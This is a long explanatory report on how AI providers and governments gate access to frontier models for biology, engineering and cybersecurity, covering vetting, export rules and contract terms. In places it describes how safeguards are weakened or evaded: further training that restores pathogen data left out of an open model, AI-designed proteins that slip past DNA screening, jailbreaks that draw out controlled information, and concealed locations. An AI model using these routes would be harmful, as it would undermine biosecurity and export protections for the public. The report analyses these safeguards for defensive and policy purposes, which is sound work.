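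Most biological AI tools have no gate. Epoch AI, a research group, surveyed 375 biological AI models in *Biology AI Models are Scaling Rapidly* (2025) and found safeguards on only 3%. Many are free to download and are becoming cheaper to run. In an early demonstration, Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing per protein target. *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) later reported that an internal Anthropic model had made more than 30 open-source tools about four times faster. Anthropic released the improved code. If costs fell in proportion, computing that cost $10,000 in the demonstration would now cost about $2,500.

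This greatly benefits small laboratories, but it also shows how limited a gate on the language model is. Someone who cannot get Mythos can still download the design tools. They lose the model's skilled help in running them, which matters most to people who cannot run the software themselves.

Under managed access, a developer would keep a design tool on its own servers and vet the people who use it. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for checking users because software cannot yet reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do, so screening the output alone is not dependable. The proposal borrows from banks, which verify their customers and watch for suspicious payments to prevent money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their scientists. The developer would compare outputs with known dangerous sequences, then look for behaviour that did not fit a user's declared research.

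The bank comparison is weak because a bank can usually see the money move, whereas a scientist can take a design away and make it somewhere else. Relying on institutions would also make access harder for independent researchers and new companies. Managed access can do more to control future tools than those whose parameters are already public.

### Withholding pathogen data from training

Developers who want to publish a model can instead leave dangerous material out of its training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this with Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. It excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. As a result, the model performed poorly on those viruses.

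Outsiders can reverse much of this by adding the missing data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) describes further training of Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, which made the model better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It also gained some ability to identify SARS-CoV-2 variants that evade immunity, though its score of 0.6 was close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The training restored some knowledge but did not produce a dependable design tool. The necessary genomes are in public databases, so excluding them from a model's training data mainly adds work for a user with computing power and expertise.

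Filtering worked better in a test on text. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents about biological threats before training language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models kept their general abilities, and training them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text did not fully restore the missing knowledge. But they could still use dangerous information when someone included it in a prompt, so a model that can search the web might find what its developer had removed. The tested models were also far smaller than those that companies now sell.

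### The older gates around the laboratory

A model's advice becomes dangerous only when someone acts on it, and scientists who handle hazardous material in the United States must pass checks that predate AI. The strictest are those of the Federal Select Agent Program, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture. The program controls about 60 pathogens and toxins, including Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory must register before it possesses any of them, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access for legal disqualifications. The rules also cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of certain listed viruses, but not conversations about those viruses.

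Institutional biosafety committees review research projects rather than the people working on them. An institution that receives funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must have such a committee. Its members, at least two of whom come from outside the institution, assess the experiment's risks and the precautions it needs. Their approval shows an AI provider that the institution and the project are real, but it doesn't show that everyone in the laboratory is trustworthy.

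Synthetic DNA is another point of control. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check customers who order sensitive sequences. US law does not require this for most orders. In a 2024 framework, the government tried to require federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screened orders. Companies would have screened sequences of at least 200 DNA letters at first, and of at least 50 from October 2026, so that buyers could not avoid the check by ordering shorter pieces.

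President Trump interrupted that plan in May 2025 with Executive Order 14292. The order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the DNA framework and 120 days to do the same for the government's policy on risky pathogen research. It also directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which can make a pathogen more harmful, until the new policy was ready. Neither replacement had appeared by the end of 2025. The Select Agent rules and the NIH's biosafety requirements stayed in force. Where policy is still unsettled, a laboratory has to follow the current terms of its grants and cannot rely on the 2024 documents.

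Design tools also make DNA screening harder, because they can propose a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) tested screening software on tens of thousands of AI-designed variants of hazardous proteins. Some of the software missed many of them. After developers updated it, the software still missed about 3% of the variants that computer analysis rated most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so the number that would have been toxic is unknown.

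### Do laboratory approvals count with AI providers?

OpenAI comes closest to accepting laboratory safeguards as evidence of trust. It says it considers biosafety and security controls before granting access through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. A committee's approval could help show that those controls exist. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a rule that would automatically admit laboratories with a Select Agent registration.

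Automatic acceptance based on official approval would work poorly for some applicants. A start-up that designs proteins entirely by computer may have no pathogens to register and no experiments for a biosafety committee to review. Official approval also cannot rule out a malicious insider. The FBI concluded that an Army laboratory scientist with authorised access to anthrax sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before the evidence could be tested at trial.

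A purpose-built certificate might be more useful. A working group convened by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has proposed standards for one in NTI's *Biosecurity Seal of Approval*. The seal would apply to institutions that handle especially dangerous pathogens or carry out certain high-risk experiments. An AI provider could treat the seal as evidence about the institution and focus its own review on the user and the project. Computational groups would still need another way to qualify for access.

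### A university virology group

Suppose a US university group developing a live chikungunya vaccine asks Claude Fable why its weakened virus grows poorly in one batch of cells. The question is routine, but the classifier flags it as virology and passes it to an Opus model, so the group gets its answer from a weaker model than the one it chose. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises researchers to record each fallback and the exact model used, and to repeat important analyses. Otherwise two colleagues using the same product could unknowingly compare answers from different models.

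The group's leader could apply to Anthropic's verification programme or to OpenAI's Rosalind Academic Plan. If the university already has an Enterprise agreement with OpenAI, the request should go through its administrators instead. A larger subscription would not help. A neighbouring laboratory's approval would not cover the group, even though both share the university's email domain.

The application could mention that the biosafety committee had approved the vaccine project. It could not include a Select Agent registration for the virus, because chikungunya is not on the list. If the group later added eastern equine encephalitis virus, which is listed, the laboratory would have to register and its staff would need FBI checks, regardless of any AI company's decision. When the group orders viral DNA, the manufacturer may ask again who they are and what they plan to do. The AI provider, the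 government and the DNA company would each examine much the same people and project, with no shared credential to spare them the repeated checks.

The group also has to be careful about how its members connect to Claude. If a member working in an unsupported country used a US-based virtual computer, that could look much like the concealment that led Anthropic to block other users and close their accounts. One of those users had sought help with a grant proposal on this virus.

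## What restricts the use of frontier AI in advanced engineering?

AI providers restrict engineers less than they restrict virologists or penetration testers. No provider is publicly known to run an access tier for designing engines, reactors or weapons comparable to the tiers for cybersecurity and biology. The nearest is Anthropic's Specialized Access, which covers penetration tests of flight software but not aircraft design. Providers may have private arrangements with aerospace firms.

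Engineers may have less need for such a tier, because general models already answer some very sensitive questions. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading US developers. The institute asked plain questions, without jailbreaks, about several types of military equipment. Working with an expert on arms export rules, it found that each model's answers about at least one type included information those rules would probably control. Nobody tested the answers by building anything from them, so some may have been wrong.

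The main restrictions come from older laws on technical information. These laws apply to whoever shares the information and depend heavily on the recipient's nationality, which a trusted access programme may not check.

### The arms, dual-use and nuclear rules

| Rules | Department in charge | What they control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) | State | Technical data about defence equipment | The design of a turbine blade for a fighter engine |
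| Export Administration Regulations (EAR) | Commerce | Technology for dual-use items and some less sensitive military ones | The design of a cooled blade for an airliner engine |
| Part 810 | Energy | Nuclear technology and help for foreign nuclear programmes | The design of a reactor core |

ITAR's nationality rule for deemed exports is stricter than the EAR's because it counts every citizenship a person has held, not only the most recent. If an engineer was born in Iran and is now only a Canadian citizen, the EAR treats a disclosure to them as an export to Canada, but ITAR treats it as an export to both Canada and Iran.

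Part 810 of the federal regulations covers unclassified knowledge about reactors, uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel. The Energy Department has pre-authorised many transfers to close partners, but transfers to countries such as China and Russia need specific approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission separately licenses exports of reactors and nuclear material.

All three sets of rules exclude much public information, so an engineer can generally discuss a textbook account of blade cooling with anyone. According to Just Security, information counts as public under ITAR only if it is released in certain ways, such as sale in bookshops or availability in libraries, while under the EAR it can be posted on any website open to the public.

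### Prompts, uploaded files and answers

Under export rules, classification depends on "informational content—not file type", according to JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*. Typing a blade's dimensions into a prompt can therefore be as serious as uploading the drawing. Simulation results can also count as technical data if they come from controlled military scenarios.

Uploading a controlled file to a hosted model may be an export if the provider's computers are abroad. If a foreign employee of the provider opens the file in the United States, that may be a deemed export. ITAR and the EAR both make an exception for unclassified data that stays encrypted from sender to recipient and stays out of certain countries. This exception helps with storage and email, but it is unlikely to cover analysis by a hosted model, which normally requires decrypting the file.

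Providers' monitoring for misuse makes it harder to use frontier AI in advanced engineering. When a safety system flags a conversation and an employee reads it, the employee's nationality matters. An engineering company may therefore want a contract that bars the provider from storing any of its data, or that lets only US citizens and permanent residents read it.

Just Security argues that the model's answer can also fall under ITAR or the EAR. A model may combine scattered public facts into a design that nobody has published, and a private reply to one user does not make that design public. But many answers only repeat published material. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on arms and security, explains that control lists also tend to cover only items that meet set technical specifications. A general answer about why blades overheat would probably fall outside them.

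It is hard to distinguish export-controlled technical information from uncontrolled information quickly enough, because an export specialist may need hours to classify information that a model produces in seconds.

### Who is the exporter?

Just Security argues that if someone in Turkey asks an American model to improve a turbine blade and the answer contains controlled technology, the exporter is the company that built and runs the model. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define an exporter as a person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item. The AI company decides who can use the model and which answers to block, while the user receives the export. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be responsible even if the user got the answer through a jailbreak.

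The word "determine" is the weak point, because a company that handles millions of conversations does not choose to send a particular design to Turkey and may not know that it has. The Bureau of Industry and Security took a different view of ordinary cloud computing in 2009, when it said that a cloud provider is generally not the exporter of the data its customers process because the customers get the main benefit.

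That approach suits uploaded files, which belong to the customer from the start. It is less convincing for a model's answer, which can contain knowledge the customer never had. It also fails in the Turkish case, because the customer is outside the United States and so cannot be the exporter under the EAR's definition. Taken literally, the Bureau's approach might mean that nobody had exported anything, which would leave a large gap in the controls.

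Responsibility for an export is clearer when an American company uses the model. If an engineer in Ohio gets a controlled design from a chatbot and forwards it to a colleague in Turkey, the engineer's company is the exporter of that message, whatever the AI provider's responsibility for the original answer. The provider's responsibility is least clear when foreign users ask the model directly. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not resolve that question because it covered whole models rather than particular answers.

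Providers have no good way to remove the risk themselves, because they cannot reliably classify each answer, and blocking every controlled subject would make the models much less useful for aerospace, electronics and university teaching. Checking users' nationality would help with part of the problem. Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the June restrictions to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), but a system that checks each user would require much more than a policy change.

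AI companies face the same issue with their own foreign staff, who may use unreleased models with fewer safeguards. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence firms already use. Under such a plan, an organisation specifies who may see controlled information, logs their access and trains them in the rules.

### Government clouds and defence networks

Defence work adds rules about where the data can go. Several of them sound alike but apply to different things:

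- FedRAMP assesses the security of a cloud service.
- The Department of War's impact levels set which of its data a cloud service may hold. Level 5 covers the most sensitive unclassified data, and Level 6 covers data classified up to Secret.
- The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, assesses a contractor's own security.

Small suppliers are most likely to face CMMC Level 2, which has 110 security requirements and applies to companies that handle controlled unclassified information, such as the drawing of a part for a military aircraft. The department had planned to start requiring Level 2 certificates from outside assessors in many new contracts from 10 November 2026. If a supplier keeps such drawings in a cloud service, the service needs at least a FedRAMP Moderate authorisation or the equivalent. An AI tool that reads the drawings raises the same issue. Even a fully certified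 supplier needs an export licence before it shows an export-controlled drawing to a foreign engineer.

On 31 August 2026, the Department of War added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its AI platform, GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The platform serves about 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Both new tools are cleared for sensitive unclassified work (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US Department Of War Deploys ChatGPT Mil, Grok For Government On GenAI.mil*).

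Security approval can take months. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for the military platform GenAI.mil in February (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). It launched almost seven months later, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. The approval covers the version on the military platform, so a supplier cannot assume that its own ChatGPT subscription has the same clearance.

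Anthropic's Claude is missing from the new line-up because of a dispute over Anthropic's bans on using it for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, which the company would not drop. In March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. In August, a federal judge in California found that this was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). But on 25 September, in a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 law on procurement security.

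According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court's reasoning covers Claude in the department's information systems, whether the department or a contractor puts it there. That reasoning would not apply to a company that uses Claude on its own computers to design airliner parts, so a supplier with both military and civil customers may have to keep two sets of AI tools.

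Less is known about classified networks. Models need separate approval for those, so a model being available on GenAI.mil does not show that anyone can use it for classified work. The NSA, which is part of the Department of War, has reportedly tested Mythos, which suggests that the exclusion of Claude may have exceptions.

### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear weapons are the only area of engineering where a US agency is known to have helped an AI company build a filter. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in a top-secret environment in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic could not easily have done this testing alone, because much of the information needed to judge Claude's answers is classified.

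After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company turned the list into a classifier. The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' chats, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

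These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, far more than in real use. A test of 400 prompts would then include about 292 harmful prompts and 108 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 3% of harmless conversations could still classify all 108 harmless prompts correctly. At that rate, it would interrupt about 30 of every 1,000 harmless conversations that nuclear engineering students have with Claude.

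Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real conversations, including some in which users asked about news from the Middle East. A second system, which assesses several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

The current state of the partnership is unclear. On 27 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic to accept his terms, President Trump turned against the company's technology. An NNSA spokesperson then told Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's products. The outcome of that review is not publicly known. Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the NNSA, but updating the list of warning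 signs would be harder.

### The Genesis Mission

Some engineers can get frontier models through the Energy Department instead of buying them. The department leads the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. In July 2026 the department demonstrated a platform with a "Model Access Gateway", where approved teams choose a model and receive an access key. The platform also offers simulation tools and data from the national laboratories, and company staff can sign in with their employer's credentials (FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026)).

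The usual way to join the Genesis Mission is to win funding for a research project. The Department of Energy chose 278 projects from thousands of applications in July, and the first-year total reached 297 by October, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Companies lead only 19 of the July projects, but 157 companies take part in them, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). A small manufacturer therefore has a better chance on a university's or laboratory's team than leading its own.

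Larger firms can also become partners. The Department of Energy lists GE Aerospace, RTX and Collins Aerospace as partners, along with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic signed up with the first 24 organisations but is not on this later list, which includes no explanation.

The gateway spares teams from buying each model separately, but the department has not said that the models it offers there have looser safeguards. Its researchers are developing versions of frontier models tuned for the department's own work, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*. Those could eventually give engineers something the general tier lacks. The July demonstration was a recorded video, and it is unclear how many teams were using the platform by December. In November the mission's director, Darío Gil, disputed reports that his office had diverted other research money to the mission,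 according to Zhang's (2026) *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

### A turbine supplier with a foreign engineer

Suppose a company in Connecticut makes cooled turbine blades and wants an AI model to suggest a better layout for the cooling holes. One of its engineers is an Indian citizen on a temporary work visa.

The company must first work out which rules cover the blade. If the blade is for an airliner engine, its design is probably hot section technology under the EAR, and the company needs a Commerce Department licence before sharing the design with her. If the blade was specially designed for a fighter engine on the ITAR list, the company needs State Department approval instead.

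Next, the company has to choose where to run the model. For the airliner blade, a commercial service might be enough if the contract keeps the data in the United States and away from the provider's foreign staff. For the fighter blade, the company would usually also need a cloud service that meets the defence rules. Running an open-weight model on its own servers would keep the drawing away from any AI provider, but the company would still need a licence to show the drawing to the Indian engineer.

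She must also stay out of any shared workspace that holds the drawing until the licence arrives. This includes old chats and any AI assistant that searches the company's files, since its answers could include the dimensions even if she didn't ask for them. The company should also treat the model's suggested layout as controlled, at least until a specialist has classified it. In the meantime, she can ask a general model about published cooling research.

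Approval for Daybreak or Mythos, or a place on a Genesis team, would not change any of this. With a green card, however, she could work on either blade without an export licence under ITAR or the EAR, although a defence contract might still limit some tasks to citizens.

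## How does an organisation become a trusted partner, and what must it accept?

Most trusted partners get their status from an AI company, either by applying or by invitation. Others get early access because the White House has approved them, and outsiders don't know how it chooses. Applicants mostly need ordinary identification and credentials, such as a passport, a company registration number or a certificate that a tester already holds. The contract is more unusual, because it lets the provider monitor the work and end access at its own discretion.

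The cybersecurity programmes publish far more about their requirements than the biology programmes do. To join a biology programme, a laboratory must identify its institution, explain its purpose and show that it has controls against misuse.

### Verifying one person

OpenAI and Anthropic both admit individuals, but only to their defensive tiers, Daybreak Blue and Defense Access. Both use Persona, a company that checks identity documents. Anthropic asks for a physical government photo ID and may also ask for a live selfie. OpenAI also looks at signals such as the state of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update. The only evidence of purpose that Anthropic lists for individuals is their own description of their security work.

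OpenAI is stricter about the account itself. The applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, which replaces passwords with passkeys. At least one passkey must be on a physical security key rather than a phone. Someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. If Persona can't read a document, the applicant gets more attempts and can then contact Anthropic through an online form, according to Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*.

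OpenAI doesn't say how long a decision will take, and a refusal is hard to challenge because support staff can't override it or explain the checks behind it. In a post on the company's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant wrote that Persona had accepted their identity but OpenAI had still refused them. Support staff reportedly could not find out why. The applicant also said Anthropic had verified them instantly.

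That is one person's account, but OpenAI has admitted that it mistakenly removed access from some individual Blue users after a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

### Applying as a company

Any employee of an organisation can start its application inside OpenAI's products, but an administrator has to submit it. Persona then emails the organisation's contact to verify the business, and OpenAI does its own review, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. If something goes wrong, OpenAI's account team confirms eligibility. After approval, an administrator still has to turn on access for particular staff or projects. Google instead takes the initial request through its cloud account team.

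OpenAI does not publish a list of documents that would satisfy its reviewers. It weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor probably favours organisations whose work protects many others. For Daybreak Red, the applicant must also make its staff log in through single sign-on, a central login system that the applicant controls. By default, the applicant can reach GPT-6 Cyber through the API only from internet addresses that OpenAI has approved.

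Anthropic is more specific. In the table below, multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and an API key is a secret code that lets software use a model.

| Tier | Evidence of purpose | Security controls | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | A description of the security work | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Two days |
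| Red Team Access | Proof of an established testing team or firm | Login that resists phishing; company accounts and devices; limits on outgoing network traffic; background checks | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authority to test critical systems, and details of work that Red Team Access blocks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and malware protection | None |

Applicants attest that they have these controls, and Anthropic does not describe any routine inspection. A false statement could therefore go undetected, but it would give Anthropic a reason to withdraw access later.

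An in-house red team has to show that its employer runs a serious security programme, for example with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate from an outside auditor. It must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs evidence of skill, such as testers' qualifications, published research or a redacted report from an earlier test.

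In early October, Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days. It now says high demand is pushing Red Team reviews beyond its two-week target. Applicants for a higher tier who already qualify for a lower tier get the lower tier while they wait.

Anthropic has also published general reasons for refusing an organisation. It may be unable to confirm what the organisation does, or it may worry that a government could force the organisation to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A refused organisation can reapply after seven days with stronger evidence, but Anthropic describes no appeal to anyone outside the team that made the decision.

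### Invitations for makers of critical software

Anthropic invited organisations to Project Glasswing because of how many people depended on their software. Each also had to meet security requirements before getting access, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). Anthropic is not known to have published a form, a review time or an appeal procedure for these invitations. In August, Anthropic said it was still working with the US government to add members, mainly organisations that protect critical infrastructure. New applicants can now use a form to apply for the equivalent tier, Specialized Access.

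Several offers to open-source maintainers resemble trusted access but mostly provide money or general models. More than 30 projects, including cURL, Go and Python, had joined an OpenAI scheme for fixing flaws when ITPro reported on it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) reports that Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help maintainers and offered qualifying maintainers six free months of an expensive subscription.

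None of these is known to relax the safeguards by itself. OpenAI warns in *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, a form for maintainers, nonprofits and infrastructure operators, that applying guarantees neither funding nor model access. A maintainer whose work triggers refusals should therefore also apply for Daybreak Blue or Defense Access.

### Access through a cloud platform

Organisations that buy a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft must still go through the AI company's review. An applicant to Anthropic creates an Anthropic account, runs a command in their cloud account to prove they control it, and then submits the same evidence as everyone else. Mythos models become available on the cloud platforms about five business days after approval. OpenAI also requires its own approval for Daybreak on Amazon Bedrock.

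Customers who use Claude through some coding tools and other products built on it can also enrol. The customer asks the product's maker for an enrolment link and uses it to apply to Anthropic. Specialized Access is not available this way.

An applicant's cloud account still affects what it can get. Most Amazon customers can't yet use Anthropic's programme on Bedrock, but they can use Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service that Anthropic lists for all three tiers. A company that has standardised on Bedrock should resolve this before it applies.

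### The White House list

In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that companies wanted places on the government's list but didn't know how to qualify. It described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The rules might be in the government's unpublished framework, but Axios reported that only companies taking part in the process would see it. Most would-be partners buy AI models rather than build them, so few are likely to have read it.

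Executive Order 14409 gives applicants little guidance. Its conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk apply to the government's own early access to a model, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Officials may expect similar things of private partners, but the order does not make these conditions entry requirements.

The only documented way onto the list is through an AI developer, as when OpenAI sent officials the names of its proposed GPT-5.6 customers. Approved partners could use the model through Bedrock, among other routes, according to Quartz. However, having a Bedrock account is not known to have helped anyone win approval.

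A company that wants early access can tell its account manager at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that it is willing to take part. It has no known form to fill in, no deadline and nobody to appeal to. If officials reject its name, or the developer never submits it, the company may not find out.

CNBC suggested in July that government selection had put the future of Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt. Both programmes have grown since, so applying to a provider remains more practical than relying on government selection. Specialized Access combines the two routes, because organisations can apply and the US government helps review their applications. Anthropic has not explained what the government looks for.

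### What the known partners have in common

The government has not named its partners, so we can only look for a pattern in the names AI companies have published. Glasswing's first members included Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase. OpenAI's security partners include Accenture, IBM, KPMG, PwC and CrowdStrike, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI launches Project Glasswing rival, Daybreak* (2026).

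Most of these organisations seem to share three features: many others depend on their software or services, they have their own security specialists, and they already did business with the AI company or belonged to its industry. This inference rests on a biased sample, because companies prefer to announce famous partners. Size does not seem essential, since OpenAI's list also includes the security-testing specialists NCC Group and SpecterOps, and OpenAI gave its early credits to Trail of Bits and Semgrep. None of this shows which features persuaded the reviewers, or whether the government looks for the same ones.

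### Which agency relationships help

Reporting software flaws is probably the most useful thing a small security firm can do before applying. Anthropic accepts a recent CVE credit as sufficient evidence from a testing firm. CVE is an international catalogue of publicly known flaws, sponsored by CISA, and a credit names whoever found the flaw. A firm can earn a credit without a government contract. Reporting a flaw to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse does not itself give a firm any status, but the flaw may later get a CVE entry that credits the finder.

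Anthropic also accepts full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a worldwide association in which such teams share information. It does not mention the American information-sharing groups that banks, hospitals and utilities run for their own sectors. Membership of one might support an applicant's description of its work, but neither provider promises to give it any weight.

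Government contracts can help an organisation get access from one AI company and count against it at another. The first question on OpenAI's form is whether the request comes from a government body or supports work for one. Such work can qualify for a government version of the programme, but a contractor may use that version only for the approved government work, not to protect its own offices or serve other clients. Anthropic may apply extra caution to a contractor whose customers are mostly military or intelligence agencies.

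Even the evidence that Anthropic lists by name carries the warning that it "doesn't guarantee approval".

### What the partner agrees to

OpenAI's Participant Addendum, the contract for organisations in its cyber programme, requires an organisation to warrant that the answers in its application are correct and to tell OpenAI about material changes. Failing to do so is a material breach. A company that applied to analyse malware and later starts selling penetration tests would have to report the change, even if nobody misused the model.

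The addendum permits only defensive and authorised security work by the organisation's own staff. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email Anthropic sent to a customer in September, also limited the looser safeguards to the uses stated in the application. Anthropic still blocked ransomware development, mass data theft and command-and-control systems, which attackers use to direct hacked computers. Red teams sometimes build command-and-control systems for realistic exercises. The email predates the current tiers, and Red Team Access now covers developing attack tools, so a red team should ask Anthropic whether building these systems is still blocked.

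#### Monitoring and data retention

Both companies monitor approved users. OpenAI looks at sequences of activity for signs of unauthorised access or data theft, according to CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*. Requests that look harmless individually may look like a break-in when viewed together. Legitimate penetration tests imitate break-ins, so approved testers should expect some false alarms.

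Anthropic has relaxed its data retention rules. When Mythos 5 launched in June, Anthropic kept every prompt and answer for 30 days, even for customers who had negotiated zero retention in their contracts. Forrester noted that customers could not opt out. Anthropic said it would log any human access to the data and would not train models on it. By October, Anthropic was letting organisations with an exemption join the programme without retention. According to its page, Anthropic now limits this arrangement to internal work, so a firm that tests clients' systems should assume that Anthropic will keep the data.

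Joining Daybreak does not change what OpenAI stores. A customer that wants zero retention must arrange it separately for the exact account and type of API request. API projects with zero retention generally also need Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect dangerous patterns while limiting who can see the customer's data.

#### Credentials, staff and nationality

Under OpenAI's addendum, an organisation is responsible for everything anyone does with its approved accounts and keys. It must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects misuse, and it may not share the credentials with outsiders.

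Anthropic is phasing out API keys in the programme, because a thief can use a stolen key until it expires. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require software to prove its identity with short-lived credentials instead. Anthropic's guidance for the two higher tiers is inconsistent, but an organisation can satisfy it by using no keys. Anthropic tells applicants to replace keys every seven days, but in its setup instructions it tells administrators to turn keys off.

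Neither OpenAI's addendum nor Anthropic's description of its programme includes a nationality rule for staff. Anthropic requires background checks for the higher tiers, and OpenAI forbids helping sanctioned organisations. The larger risk comes from the government, which in June gave Anthropic roughly 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals from two models, according to Quartz. Export law still applies to any controlled information that staff see while using a model.

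#### Findings, liability and loss of access

Partners are more often allowed than required to share what they find. At first, Glasswing members had to keep their findings within the programme. In May, Anthropic began letting them tell regulators, industry bodies and the public, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure practice (Quartz, 2026). That practice normally gives the software's maker time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. OpenAI's addendum does not require partners to share flaws with OpenAI or the government, though client contracts or other laws may.

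OpenAI can suspend access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. It can also demand new documents or impose new conditions. Individuals who remove their only qualifying security key can lose access, and then have to verify their identity again. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It has a form for disputing a wrongly blocked request, but has not described a way to appeal against losing access altogether.

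The most expensive term may be the indemnity in OpenAI's addendum. If someone uses the organisation's approved credentials in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim, the organisation must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limits on a customer's liability. If criminals stole a key and attacked a hospital with it, OpenAI could argue that the organisation had to pay, even though it was also a victim. A small firm might not survive a claim that a large bank could absorb. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to accept the indemnity.

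### A 60-person testing firm

Suppose a penetration-testing firm in Denver has 60 employees, 40 of them testers. One tester is a Brazilian citizen who works in Denver on a temporary visa, and another is a Polish citizen who works from Warsaw. The firm wants AI help to test clients' networks.

Individual verification would not be enough for the firm. A tester could get Daybreak Blue or Defense Access for independent research, but the approval would cover only that person, and neither tier is designed for penetration testing. A tester with Defense Access could use it for bug bounties in their own time, but not for the firm's paid work.

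The firm's best option at Anthropic is to apply for Red Team Access from a Claude Enterprise or API account. One CVE credit in the firm's own name would meet the evidence requirement. Without a credit or an accreditation, the firm would have to show all of the following:

- a business registration that is at least a year old;
- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with recognised qualifications in offensive security;
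- a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months.

At first, approval would cover only tests of the firm's own systems. The firm would then apply separately to offer its testing as a managed service, which takes about another week and needs a company officer to sign off. If Anthropic met its targets, the firm could start client work after about three weeks, but current delays make that optimistic.

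The tier allows 75 users, which is enough for all 40 testers, but every administrator of the API account also counts towards the limit. If the firm exceeded it, everyone there would lose access until the firm removed someone. Only members of the team named in the application may join, which probably excludes the sales and finance staff.

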